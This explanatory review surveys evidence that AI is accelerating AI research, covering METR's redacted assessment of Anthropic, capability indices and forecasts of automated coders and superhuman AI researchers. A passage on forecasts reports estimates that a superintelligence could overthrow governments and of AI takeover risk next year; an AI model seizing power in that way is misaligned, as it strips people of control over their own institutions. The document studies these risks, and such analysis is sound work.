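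As AI improves, it gets harder to find people who will work without it, so this kind of trial becomes less reliable just as its result becomes more important. METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments, and trials that assign AI access by developer instead of by task. Even a perfect trial would only measure how quickly people finish tasks, not whether a company's next model arrives sooner or is any better.

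### The Epoch Capabilities Index

To find out whether models are improving faster, we need a scale that covers several years. Single benchmarks don't last that long, because new models soon get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Cunningham and colleagues also used, gets around this by giving each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D. The model's expected score on the benchmark is then

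score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a describes how sharply scores rise with capability. Epoch AI chooses the values that best fit all the known results. An old model and a new one may never have taken the same test, but models in between took some of each, and these link the two.

On this scale, Epoch AI puts the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and the October 2024 version at about 134. The units are arbitrary, so a model with 160 points isn't twice as capable as one with 80, and "twice as fast" only means twice as many points per year. If the same improvement in capability earns more points higher on the scale, steady progress will look like acceleration.

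Anthropic has its own version, the AECI, which also uses internal benchmarks. The company can include models it never released, dating them from the day most employees could use them. Outsiders see a model only when it goes on sale, when it may already have been helping with research for months.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. They did not try out Anthropic's unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyze the data.

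Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them. The judgement draws on evidence of several kinds, of which the public can see mainly the AECI:

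- In the main analysis, AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.
- Under other reasonable choices, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9.
- When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4.

The confidence interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes largely from different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. Every version shows some acceleration, but the lowest estimate is too slight to matter much for a forecast.

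METR also tried to find out what caused the acceleration. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is consistent with Kaplan's later remark that algorithmic progress has dominated. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. For October 2026, it guessed that about 80 percent of the acceleration was due to AI. If this means 80 percent of the extra speed, a company moving at twice its old pace would move at 1.2 times that pace without AI's contribution.

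The 80 percent is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's own staff didn't agree on the figure. One researcher said that staff used to skip some experiments because coding a single idea could take up to two days, and that with AI's help they now test many more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Staff also said that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR on "signs of life" that this could happen soon. So METR was mostly measuring how much AI helps human researchers.

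### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic was allowed to redact anything in the report that wasn't already public. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to say where a redaction mattered, and it published a table describing the missing evidence in general terms. That evidence includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

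Despite these gaps, readers can at least argue about the AECI trend. But they can't check the reasons for the 80 percent estimate, or for another finding reported in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The missing details about bottlenecks are especially unfortunate, because that finding bears directly on whether chips, data or training time will limit the feedback.

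METR also disclosed some weaknesses in the process. One team member had received and turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. METR added that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies.

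### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

The difference between 1.7 and 2 matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages dangerous capabilities, includes a doubling in its threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the July 2026 version of the threshold has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also be plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to more compute or other inputs.

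Anthropic's public risk report in August stated that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered a figure above two plausible. Brinsa reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

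Anthropic wrote in the document it filed in early November, before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra reads METR's report as showing that the company already has. That is plausible but not certain, because METR and the policy use different baselines. METR compares the present with the average rate over about a year and a half, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If Anthropic's progress was unusually slow for part of METR's period, twice METR's baseline rate could be less than twice the policy's.

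### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. The argument has four steps:

| Step | Speed-up | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Overall progress in capabilities | 2 | METR's judgement, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible |
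| Software progress | 2 to 3 | Assumption about software's share of past progress |
| Research labour, at the start | 4 to 9 | Assumption that labour and chips for experiments matter equally |
| Research labour, now | About 10 | Assumption about how quickly ideas get harder to find |

The second step is needed because effective compute depends on training compute as well as software. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to supply all of the extra progress. Suppose software and compute each used to add 5 points a year to some index. For the total to double from 10 points a year to 20 while compute still adds 5, software has to add 15, three times as much as before. If software had instead contributed two thirds of past progress, it would have to add 2.5 times as much as before. Cotra uses a wider range of 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share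 of it are both uncertain.

The third step accounts for the chips that researchers need to test their ideas. If labour and experiments have equal weight, the speed of software progress rises with the square root of labour. A twofold speed-up then needs four times the labour, and a threefold speed-up needs nine times. Kwa uses the same kind of model in the opposite direction. With Greenblatt's weights, these speed-ups would need about 3.5 and 7.4 times the labour. If researchers can't easily replace chips with labour, they would need more labour for the same speed-up, and beyond a certain point no amount would be enough.

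The last step accounts for diminishing returns. Faster progress uses up the easier discoveries sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing just to sustain the new pace. Cotra guesses that it is now about tenfold, but emphasizes that it could be substantially higher or lower. A tenfold uplift here means that each researcher gets ten days of thinking, reading and typing done in a day, which is worth more than having ten times as many researchers, who would have to coordinate.

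The chain of calculations greatly magnifies any error in its first number, the overall acceleration. If software used to supply half of all progress, an acceleration of 1.3 implies a labour uplift of about 2.6 before the last step, while an acceleration of 3 implies an uplift of 25. Neither acceleration would have surprised METR.

Cotra notes that the result is close to the 12-fold gain in Anthropic's Slack polls, but this is weak support because the polls were imprecise. Kwa's analysis instead finds an uplift of 2.5 to research labour, which, put through the second and third steps in reverse, would make overall progress only about 1.3 times as fast. Kwa's estimate covers coding alone and comes from the second quarter of 2026, when Anthropic's models were weaker. For both estimates to be right, the uplift must have roughly quadrupled within about half a year, or AI must be helping a great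 deal with work other than coding.

### A single jump or a lasting trend

Mythos Preview scored well above the earlier trend in April 2026. One exceptional model can look like faster growth, depending on where the new trend line starts. When Anthropic placed the break in the trend at Claude Opus 4.5, it estimated that growth had risen from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.9. When it placed the break at Opus 4.6, only two months before Mythos Preview, it estimated a rise from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.3. Neither estimate could establish whether the next models would keep improving at that rate. For this reason, Epoch AI compared several shapes of growth in its own test for acceleration, including a straight line, a line with a single bend, and an exponential curve.

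Later models have made a single jump a less likely explanation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone could fit one step at Mythos Preview followed by growth at the old rate. The newer internal models don't fit this account, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. The acceleration also surprised some people who had expected little, such as Greenblatt, who had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

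A slow period before October 2025 would also make the later growth look faster than it is. METR accepts this possibility, and newer data can't rule it out because the problem is in the baseline.

### Tuning to benchmarks

A company can raise its models' benchmark scores by training them on similar tasks, without improving them as much at anything else. Other measures built from such tasks would then rise too, so a faster trend in METR's time horizons is only partly independent confirmation.

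The estimate of 1.4 for all developers may be a sign of this problem, but METR gives two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case the 1.9 exaggerates its acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case comparing them with other companies' models could be misleading. Many of Anthropic's benchmarks are also close to saturation. A cautious reader could reasonably take 1.4 as the central figure. AI's contribution would then be real but modest, and Cotra's chain would give a labour uplift of about 3 instead of 10.

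### Tasks with clear answers

METR's conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, which a program or another model can grade. The Naam essay that compared benchmark horizons with company data also reports that the length of real tasks AI could complete inside OpenAI, at an 80 percent success rate, grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's measurements would predict. If the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening, that is a more serious problem for the near view than a constant gap, which would only cause a delay. But the data cover only four months at one company, and the essay compares them with an extrapolation rather than another measurement.

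People who hold the near view can partly answer this. Much AI research consists of implementing and testing ideas that are already specified. If AI does that part faster, researchers can test more ideas, as the researcher who used to skip experiments told METR. This can speed up development of the next model even if AI remains poor at messy work. The speedup can't continue indefinitely without better judgement about which ideas to test, and the AECI measures very little of that judgement.

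### Evidence that outsiders can't inspect

The public evidence alone supports an acceleration somewhere between 1.1 and 2.9. Anyone who accepts a doubling that is mostly due to AI is relying on METR's reading of the redacted material. METR wrote that readers have to do this "much more than would be ideal". It also noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full publication might not have ended the disagreement.

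Anthropic has mixed incentives when reporting how much AI speeds up its research. The company was preparing to sell shares, and rapid progress might appeal to investors. But a confirmed doubling would also meet a threshold in its policy and strengthen the case for regulation. According to Chan and Huamani, METR found that the August risk report had understated the acceleration, which would be surprising if the company were trying to make its progress look as fast as possible. McCandlish, who also oversees Anthropic's scaling policy, conceded that the redactions make METR's findings harder to check. McCandlish agreed with many of those findings, including that AI is making the company's research faster, but added that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

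## How the evidence is turned into a date

Five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, the AI Futures Project used it to move its forecasts earlier. To turn an estimate of how fast AI is progressing into a date, a forecaster has to choose a milestone, find a measured trend that leads towards it, decide what value on that trend counts as reaching it, and decide whether AI's own help with research will change the trend. The AI Futures Project publishes these choices, so readers can see which parts of a date come from data and which from judgement.

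### A forecast step by step

The project's first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that a leading AI company would rather keep than its human programmers if it had to choose. To forecast its arrival, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), extrapolated coding uplift. They subtract 1 from it, because an uplift of 1 means no help at all, and assume that the remainder grows exponentially. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers at AI companies twice as fast, that the extra speed doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold uplift. The extra speed then has to grow from 1 to 19:

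log₂(19) × 5 months ≈ 4.25 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

This gives May 2028.

A large error in the starting value changes the date by only about a year. Kokotajlo's evidence for that value ranged from METR's second trial, which implied an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, to an Anthropic survey with an average of 4. Starting from 1.2 gives May 2029, and 4 gives September 2027. The doubling time is a bigger worry because it comes mainly from two Anthropic surveys seven months apart. In a footnote, the AI Futures Project describes the first result as the median among 30 heavy users of the company's coding tool and the second as a geometric mean, so some of the apparent growth may come from the different methods. At face value, the surveys imply a doubling about every two months. Kokotajlo lengthened this to five months, partly out of deference to colleagues.

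The AI Futures Project had previously extrapolated METR's time horizons, but it was hard to decide how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need. In the project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Kokotajlo wondered whether the answer was one month or 100 years. Going from one to the other takes about ten doublings, or more than three years at four months each. According to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he later cut the horizon he required from three years to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At the same doubling rate, that brings the date about six months closer.

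The project also extrapolates AI companies' revenue. In August, all three trends gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But he had guessed the parameters for all three, and the project admits that its members may have unconsciously favored values that confirmed their existing views.

The full model adds AI's help with research, changes in the supply of chips and staff, and many random draws of the uncertain inputs. Its users can still disagree widely. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50 percent chance of an Automated Coder by November 2027 and a 90 percent chance by April 2030. Eli Lifland, working with the same model and evidence, gave a 50 percent chance by January 2030 and a 90 percent chance by October 2070. Lifland had moved the dates later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of data.

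### From AI 2027 to the end of 2026

The project is best known for *AI 2027* (April 2025), a scenario by Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues in which AI takes over coding and then research, and becomes superintelligent, during 2027. They considered 2027 the single most likely year, but it was not their median, the date by which they gave an even chance. Suppose a forecaster gives 20 percent to 2027, 15 percent each to 2028 and 2029, and spreads the rest thinly over later decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is the end of 2029. Kokotajlo's median was 2028, and Alexander suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers think of the scenario as faster than about 80 percent of the possibilities.

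In December 2025 a new model moved the project's dates for full coding automation three to five years later. The shift came mostly from changes in the modelling and had little to do with events. In the comparison that gave a five-year shift, about two years came from reducing the effect of automation before that milestone. The old model contained a bug, and it assumed that doubling the speed of research would always double the growth of software efficiency, with no allowance for ideas getting harder to find. Slower expected growth in chips and staff added about a year, counting the chips needed for experiments added another, and the rest came from revised parameters.

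Several newspapers oversimplified this change. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) says that they compared the old most likely year with a new median-type date, and that some mistook Lifland's parameters for Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo's median for AGI, which the project defines as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, had moved from 2028 to December 2030.

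The project also checked its scenario against events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress had gone at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to 75 percent. The scenario had an AI scoring 85 percent on a standard coding benchmark by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5 percent. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the prediction. METR's time horizons were on schedule compared with the model behind the scenario, but grew at only two thirds of the pace shown in an erroneous graph the project had published, so the grade depends on which prediction is used.

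Then the dates came closer again. In April 2026 Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, largely because time horizons were doubling faster than he had assumed, and in August it reached November 2027. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately and substantially slowed development. Their methods gave these dates:

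| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only simulations in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Research uplift gained per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
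| Tom Davidson's simple model of a software-driven explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Exponential extrapolation of uplift reported by staff | Mid-2028 |

Several of the methods rely on figures from Anthropic, so there are fewer independent dates than methods. Davidson's model assumes that a software-driven explosion happens, so it can't be evidence that one will. The extrapolation of research taste is more persuasive because it requires only that the recent pace continue. But it still depends on judgments of how good AI's research taste is now and how good it has to become.

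### What a 4 percent miss implies

In August, even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the project, gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November. The project now thinks this has happened. One unlikely outcome doesn't refute the model, but it should reduce our trust in it. If a rival model had given the same outcome a 20 percent chance, our credence in that model relative to this one should rise at least fivefold.

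The low probability is also a reason to doubt the 1.7, which nobody observed directly. METR seems to estimate that Anthropic is moving at 2 times its old pace with AI's contribution and would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace without it, and the ratio of those estimates is about 1.7. The same calculation gives only 1.3 if it starts from METR's estimate of 1.4 for all developers.

The February 2027 date depends on the 1.7 being correct. With Kokotajlo's August settings, fewer than one simulation in 25 reaches that speed by November, so the date comes from a few extreme runs of a model whose latest forecast was badly wrong. The date moves later if the simulations must also match a plausible 1.2-fold speed-up in May. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error and reached no strong conclusion. Until they find the cause, February deserves less weight than the simpler extrapolations,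 and all of the dates need a margin of error of years. Within twelve months, the project had moved its forecasts years later because of errors in a model and then years earlier because of new evidence.

Tadepalli, who had at first largely endorsed METR's findings, gives a more detailed reply in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026). METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as an important cause, but not faster growth in compute for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. In one model, doubling the usual growth rate of experiment compute would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast, with no additional help from AI.

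Tadepalli also doubts that AI has made Anthropic's researchers seven or more times as fast. In the same model, a sevenfold speed-up implies that the company would rather lose 98 percent of its researchers than its best AI. When OpenAI asked its own staff a similar question, the median researcher said they would give up 40 percent of the team's headcount, or 30 percent of its compute, to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. However, that is the speed-up over GPT-5.2, so it leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave.

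The recent acceleration may also have been a one-time increase in pace. In a November 2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger points out that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and then kept improving at a roughly steady rate. Progress in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor a year later, perhaps because Anthropic was late to large-scale reinforcement learning. If so, the new pace might continue without accelerating further. That would undermine the methods that assume a growing contribution from AI, but the straight-line extrapolation of research taste would still give 2027.

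### Forecasts of different events

Most of the other prominent forecasts are for different milestones. The closest comparison for the Superhuman AI Researcher is Mowshowitz's forecast, a probability somewhat below 50% for 2027.

Paul Christiano's figures concern what a superintelligence could do to people. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarizes his view as a one in three chance that within a year, without any slowdown, there could be a superintelligence able to overthrow the government. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports a lower figure for an actual takeover. The two are compatible because an AI could have the ability to seize power and not use it. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano also sees a 50 percent chance of disaster if companies press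 ahead as fast as they can, but that estimate isn't a timeline.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Marcus nearly contradict each other on superintelligence itself. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel expects it by 2030, although he had argued for a year and a half that models' poor ability to learn limits their usefulness. Marcus thinks it will most likely not arrive this decade.

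Hassabis and his DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg forecast AGI instead. Hassabis expects it within four years, and since 2001 Legg has given even odds of human-level AI by 2028. Neither forecast covers how long superintelligence would take after that.

The economist-minded case for long timelines now also leaves room for an intelligence explosion within a few years. Ege Erdil, one of the researchers who estimated r from computer chess, has a median of 2040 for full automation. But in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Patel's discussion with him and Kokotajlo, Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo gave it more than 50 percent. Both agreed that the difference wasn't huge and that either figure called for serious preparation, so a late median isn't a reason to ignore the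 next two years.

Surveys of researchers give much later dates, but they are old, and the answers depend heavily on how the question is asked. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047. The median date for machines being able to do every occupation was 2116, even though a machine that outperforms humans at every task could presumably do any job. In 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence found that about three quarters of respondents doubted that scaling up current approaches would lead to AGI, but that question was about a method rather than a date. Both surveys came before the mathematical results of 2026, so they are better evidence of what researchers thought then than of what they think now.

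### How earlier forecasts turned out

Some of the oldest forecasts look surprisingly good. The roboticist Hans Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg all estimated how much computation a human brain does and when computers would match it. Around 2000, Kurzweil and Legg predicted human-level AI in the late 2020s, and they have kept to those dates. Moravec had used the same method in 1988 to predict it by 2010, but later moved the date to 2040, so the method didn't guarantee a good forecast.

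Cotra's more careful version in 2020 did worse. It estimated the computation needed to train a system comparable to a brain, and gave a median of 2050 for AI with an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that the forecast was close on spending and the price of computation, but assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30 percent a year. They actually improved by about 200 percent a year. Over five years, the assumed rate gives a gain of less than fourfold, and the actual rate more than 240-fold. Cotra had warned at the time that the assumption about algorithms rested on very little research.

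Some short-term forecasts have overestimated progress, and others have underestimated it. In August 2025, Greenblatt reported in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the very fast progress he had thought possible that year hadn't happened. Kokotajlo drew on Greenblatt's analysis when he moved his median to the end of 2029. Five months later, Cotra predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Within two months that prediction looked too low, and by November METR reported tasks of about a working week, close to Cotra's 80th percentile.

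Confident forecasts of AI's effects on particular jobs have often been too early. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, and hospitals still employ them. A system can do well on a test long before an employer can replace a worker with it, so the same forecaster could expect benchmark progress too late and effects on jobs too early.

### Lost conditions and shared sources

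Since August 2026 the AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if companies went as fast as technically feasible. Before that, its members hadn't agreed on whether to allow for a slowdown. Readers can easily miss this condition. The project's own November headline was "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", and the exception for a deliberate slowdown appears only in the text. Suppose someone thinks a milestone has a 60 percent chance of being reached by the end of 2027 if there is no slowdown, and that there is a one in four chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it. The overall probability of reaching it by then is 45 percent. If companies do slow down, a missed date won't show that the original forecast was wrong.

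The agreement among forecasters in November is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it rests largely on one heavily redacted report from METR. That report was the biggest single influence on Lifland and colleagues. Cotra used it to argue that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, and Mowshowitz presents Christiano's new predictions as another prominent reaction to it. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026), then shortened his timelines further after hearing Christiano.

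Forecasts from AI company executives call for caution because the executives need investors. Marcus recalls that Musk promised AGI by 2025. But executives also see unreleased models months before anyone else, so their forecasts can still be informative. The AI Futures Project gives some weight to company researchers who expect automated research soon, because if none of them expected it, there would be good reason to doubt it. The project has its own interest in short timelines, since they add urgency to its campaign for an international agreement to slow AI development.

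## Whether faster AI research would produce general ability and wider change

The AI Futures Project's 2027 dates are for AI that can do AI research. Many people who take such dates seriously expect much more to follow. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates three predictions: AI will soon automate most of its own development, this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any person at almost every cognitive task, and those systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive. Someone could accept the first prediction and doubt the other two.

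The AI researcher Nathan Lambert takes roughly this position in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026). He expects models to become superhuman engineers of large chip clusters within a few years, which would make experiments far easier but wouldn't make the models "dramatically different in nature". *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* describes a similar world in the late 2020s and early 2030s, in which AI is vastly superhuman at mathematics but worse than people at most white-collar jobs, and the world economy grows by less than 10 percent a year. As of December 2026, the mathematical part of that scenario is well on its way to coming true.

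### Skills that need practice

Tom Reed's *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) makes the most detailed case for expecting such a split. It argues that AI systems become good at what they get to practice, and that AI companies have no way to let them practice most things. Developers now improve models largely by building simulated tasks with automatic scoring. Mechanize, a company that sells such tasks, describes an engineer spending a week on each one to fix a single failure in a leading model. Reed thinks this piecemeal work would be unnecessary if training on some tasks reliably produced ability at all the others.

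The internet contains programmers' actual work, in the form of code, but for most other jobs it contains only descriptions and advice. Plenty of people have written about negotiating or running a company, but they left no record of each step that a model could learn from. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. A learning method that needed only a thousandth as many examples would not solve the problem, because for most jobs those examples don't exist.

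Reed has two objections to simulating the missing experience. First, an AI in a data center can tell whether its successor scores better in a simulated restaurant, but not whether it would run a real one better. Even in programming, human maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted on SWE-bench, a standard coding test. Second, some information doesn't exist until people act, a point Reed borrows from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Customers reveal what they want by choosing among real products, so nobody can work out all their preferences in advance.

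Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed also distrust simulation. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they think the world is so much more complex than any simulator that a system has to keep learning while in use. They have founded a company to build such systems, so they have a stake in this view. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra describes Narayanan's related argument that products such as self-driving cars have to fail under real conditions before developers can fix them, which takes time, and that people may not want to be the test subjects.

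Reed expects that AI systems improving themselves in isolation would produce a "Goodhart Singularity", in which test scores soar but much of the improvement disappears outside the laboratory. The term refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed says the claim about missing data is partly a guess and makes an exception for coding, where an AI company is its own customer. That exception also covers much of AI research, so even if Reed is right, an intelligence explosion could still happen there, and the argument limits only its wider effects.

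### What carries over to other work

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) replies that people confuse a trained network with the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess is no good at Go, but the algorithm behind Google DeepMind's AlphaZero trained networks that mastered each game. Researchers developed the transformer for text, and it also works for images, sound and robot control. People learn string theory with brains that evolved for hunting. Automated researchers could therefore look for a learning method that needs no more examples than a person does, and models could use it to learn new jobs without the researchers having to teach them each one.

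Reed had asked how they could compare such methods without a varied set of real problems. In response, Forethought proposes developing a method on coding and mathematics, then testing it on unfamiliar games, specialized accounting software or a government's computer systems. A method that copes with all of these would probably cope with much other office work. This argument is convincing for work done on a computer, but less so for work that depends on other people's reactions, because the test would have to involve real people.

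The reply also concedes that AI would still need examples from each job. Forethought calculates that companies could collect more than 300 years of experience in an occupation by having 1,000 people record their screens and wear cameras for four months. That would provide a lot of practice at routine tasks, but four months is too short to show the results of decisions that take years to play out, such as those about a company's strategy or a new building.

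Many employers would also refuse to hand over data that gives them an advantage over competitors. Forethought expects AI companies to offer very high prices, or to train a separate model that only the employer can use. Reed mentions that an AI company could also get around refusals by building its own factories and recording its own workers, which would be more expensive. Forethought guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to do most work within a year of a software-driven explosion. This depends on the explosion producing a learning method as efficient as a person's, and on employers then cooperating. People already learn that efficiently, so it is possible, but that doesn't show how much research it would take to develop such a method. Forethought is also unsure how much the efficiency of training from scratch has improved so far.

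Dwarkesh Patel has evidence that partly supports each side. He and a Princeton student compared the training data and network designs of 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. This fits Reed's suspicion that learning algorithms haven't improved much. But the data had improved mainly through filtering and generating synthetic text, which machine-learning researchers can do without expertise in other fields, so automated researchers could presumably continue that work. The finding applies less well to jobs that hardly anyone has recorded, since there is little data to filter.

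### Whether an explosion needs broad deployment

Reed drew on Patel's earlier idea of a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve by working throughout the economy. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) expected most progress beyond AGI to come from continual learning, the ability to keep learning on the job. Copies of a model would do different jobs and pool what they learned. Patel thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years.

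Patel illustrated the need for learning on the job with a conversation between a biologist and an AI researcher. Part of the biologist's work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. The researcher said it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel thought this missed the point, because every laboratory prepares slides differently and every job contains hundreds of such small tasks. In his view, employers value people because nobody has to build a training program for each task. He found it "super implausible" that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn would discover how to give that ability to their successors.

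In August 2026, Patel still thought that models couldn't do whole jobs as well as people if they could only leave notes for the next session. Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* compares this to a line of students who have never touched a saxophone. Each plays once and writes advice for the next, but no amount of advice will let a beginner play well on the first try.

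By November, Patel had dropped broad deployment as a condition. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects automated AI research to lead to systems at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. AI's results in mathematics changed his mind, because he thinks AI research also consists largely of well-defined problems that reward persistence and knowledge of neighboring fields. He still thinks today's models learn poorly on the job, but he now expects AI researchers to find the solution.

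Patel compares GPT-3 with GPT-6 to explain why narrow progress would bring general ability. GPT-6 is narrow in that it can't do his video editor's job, yet it does practically everything better than GPT-3. He argues that if automated researchers made that much progress in a year, the resulting system would again be better at practically everything. He also points out that developers first tuned reasoning models on school mathematics and simple code, and the models now help with many other kinds of work.

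This is a good reason to expect some transfer, and it counts against the most pessimistic reading of Reed. But we can't infer from the comparison what research inside a data center would achieve alone. Between GPT-3 and GPT-6, companies also bought far more chips, paid experts in many fields to write training tasks, and learned from hundreds of millions of users. An isolated research program would have the better algorithms but lack most of these other inputs.

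### Why adoption might stay slow

Even if a company built a system that could learn any job, other organizations would still have to put it to work. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI is "normal" in the way electricity and the internet are. They expect it to transform the economy gradually. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give the latest version of this argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They take recursive self-improvement seriously and expect capabilities to keep rising quickly, but think the pace of social change depends more on how quickly people and organizations can adapt.

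In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) treats self-improvement, humanlike ability, economic transformation and superintelligence as separate things, none of which implies any other. He thinks existing models could transform the economy, given a couple of decades. During that time, organizations would have to make AI reliable, connect it to their existing systems, give it knowledge that professionals have never written down, and change regulations that forbid its use.

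Benchmark scores can hide how unreliable an agent is. An agent that is right 70 percent of the time might always succeed on 70 percent of tasks, so a company could give it only those tasks. Or it might fail unpredictably on 30 percent of attempts at any task, which would make it nearly useless without supervision. Narayanan's team measured accuracy and reliability in models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose sharply, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Those results predate the models of autumn 2026.

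In a 2025 essay, Patel called blaming slow adoption "cope", an excuse for models that aren't good enough. Patel argued that skilled immigrants start work in a new country without waiting decades for the economy to adapt. A true AGI should be even easier to employ, since it could read all of a company's documents in minutes and an employer could copy one that already worked well.

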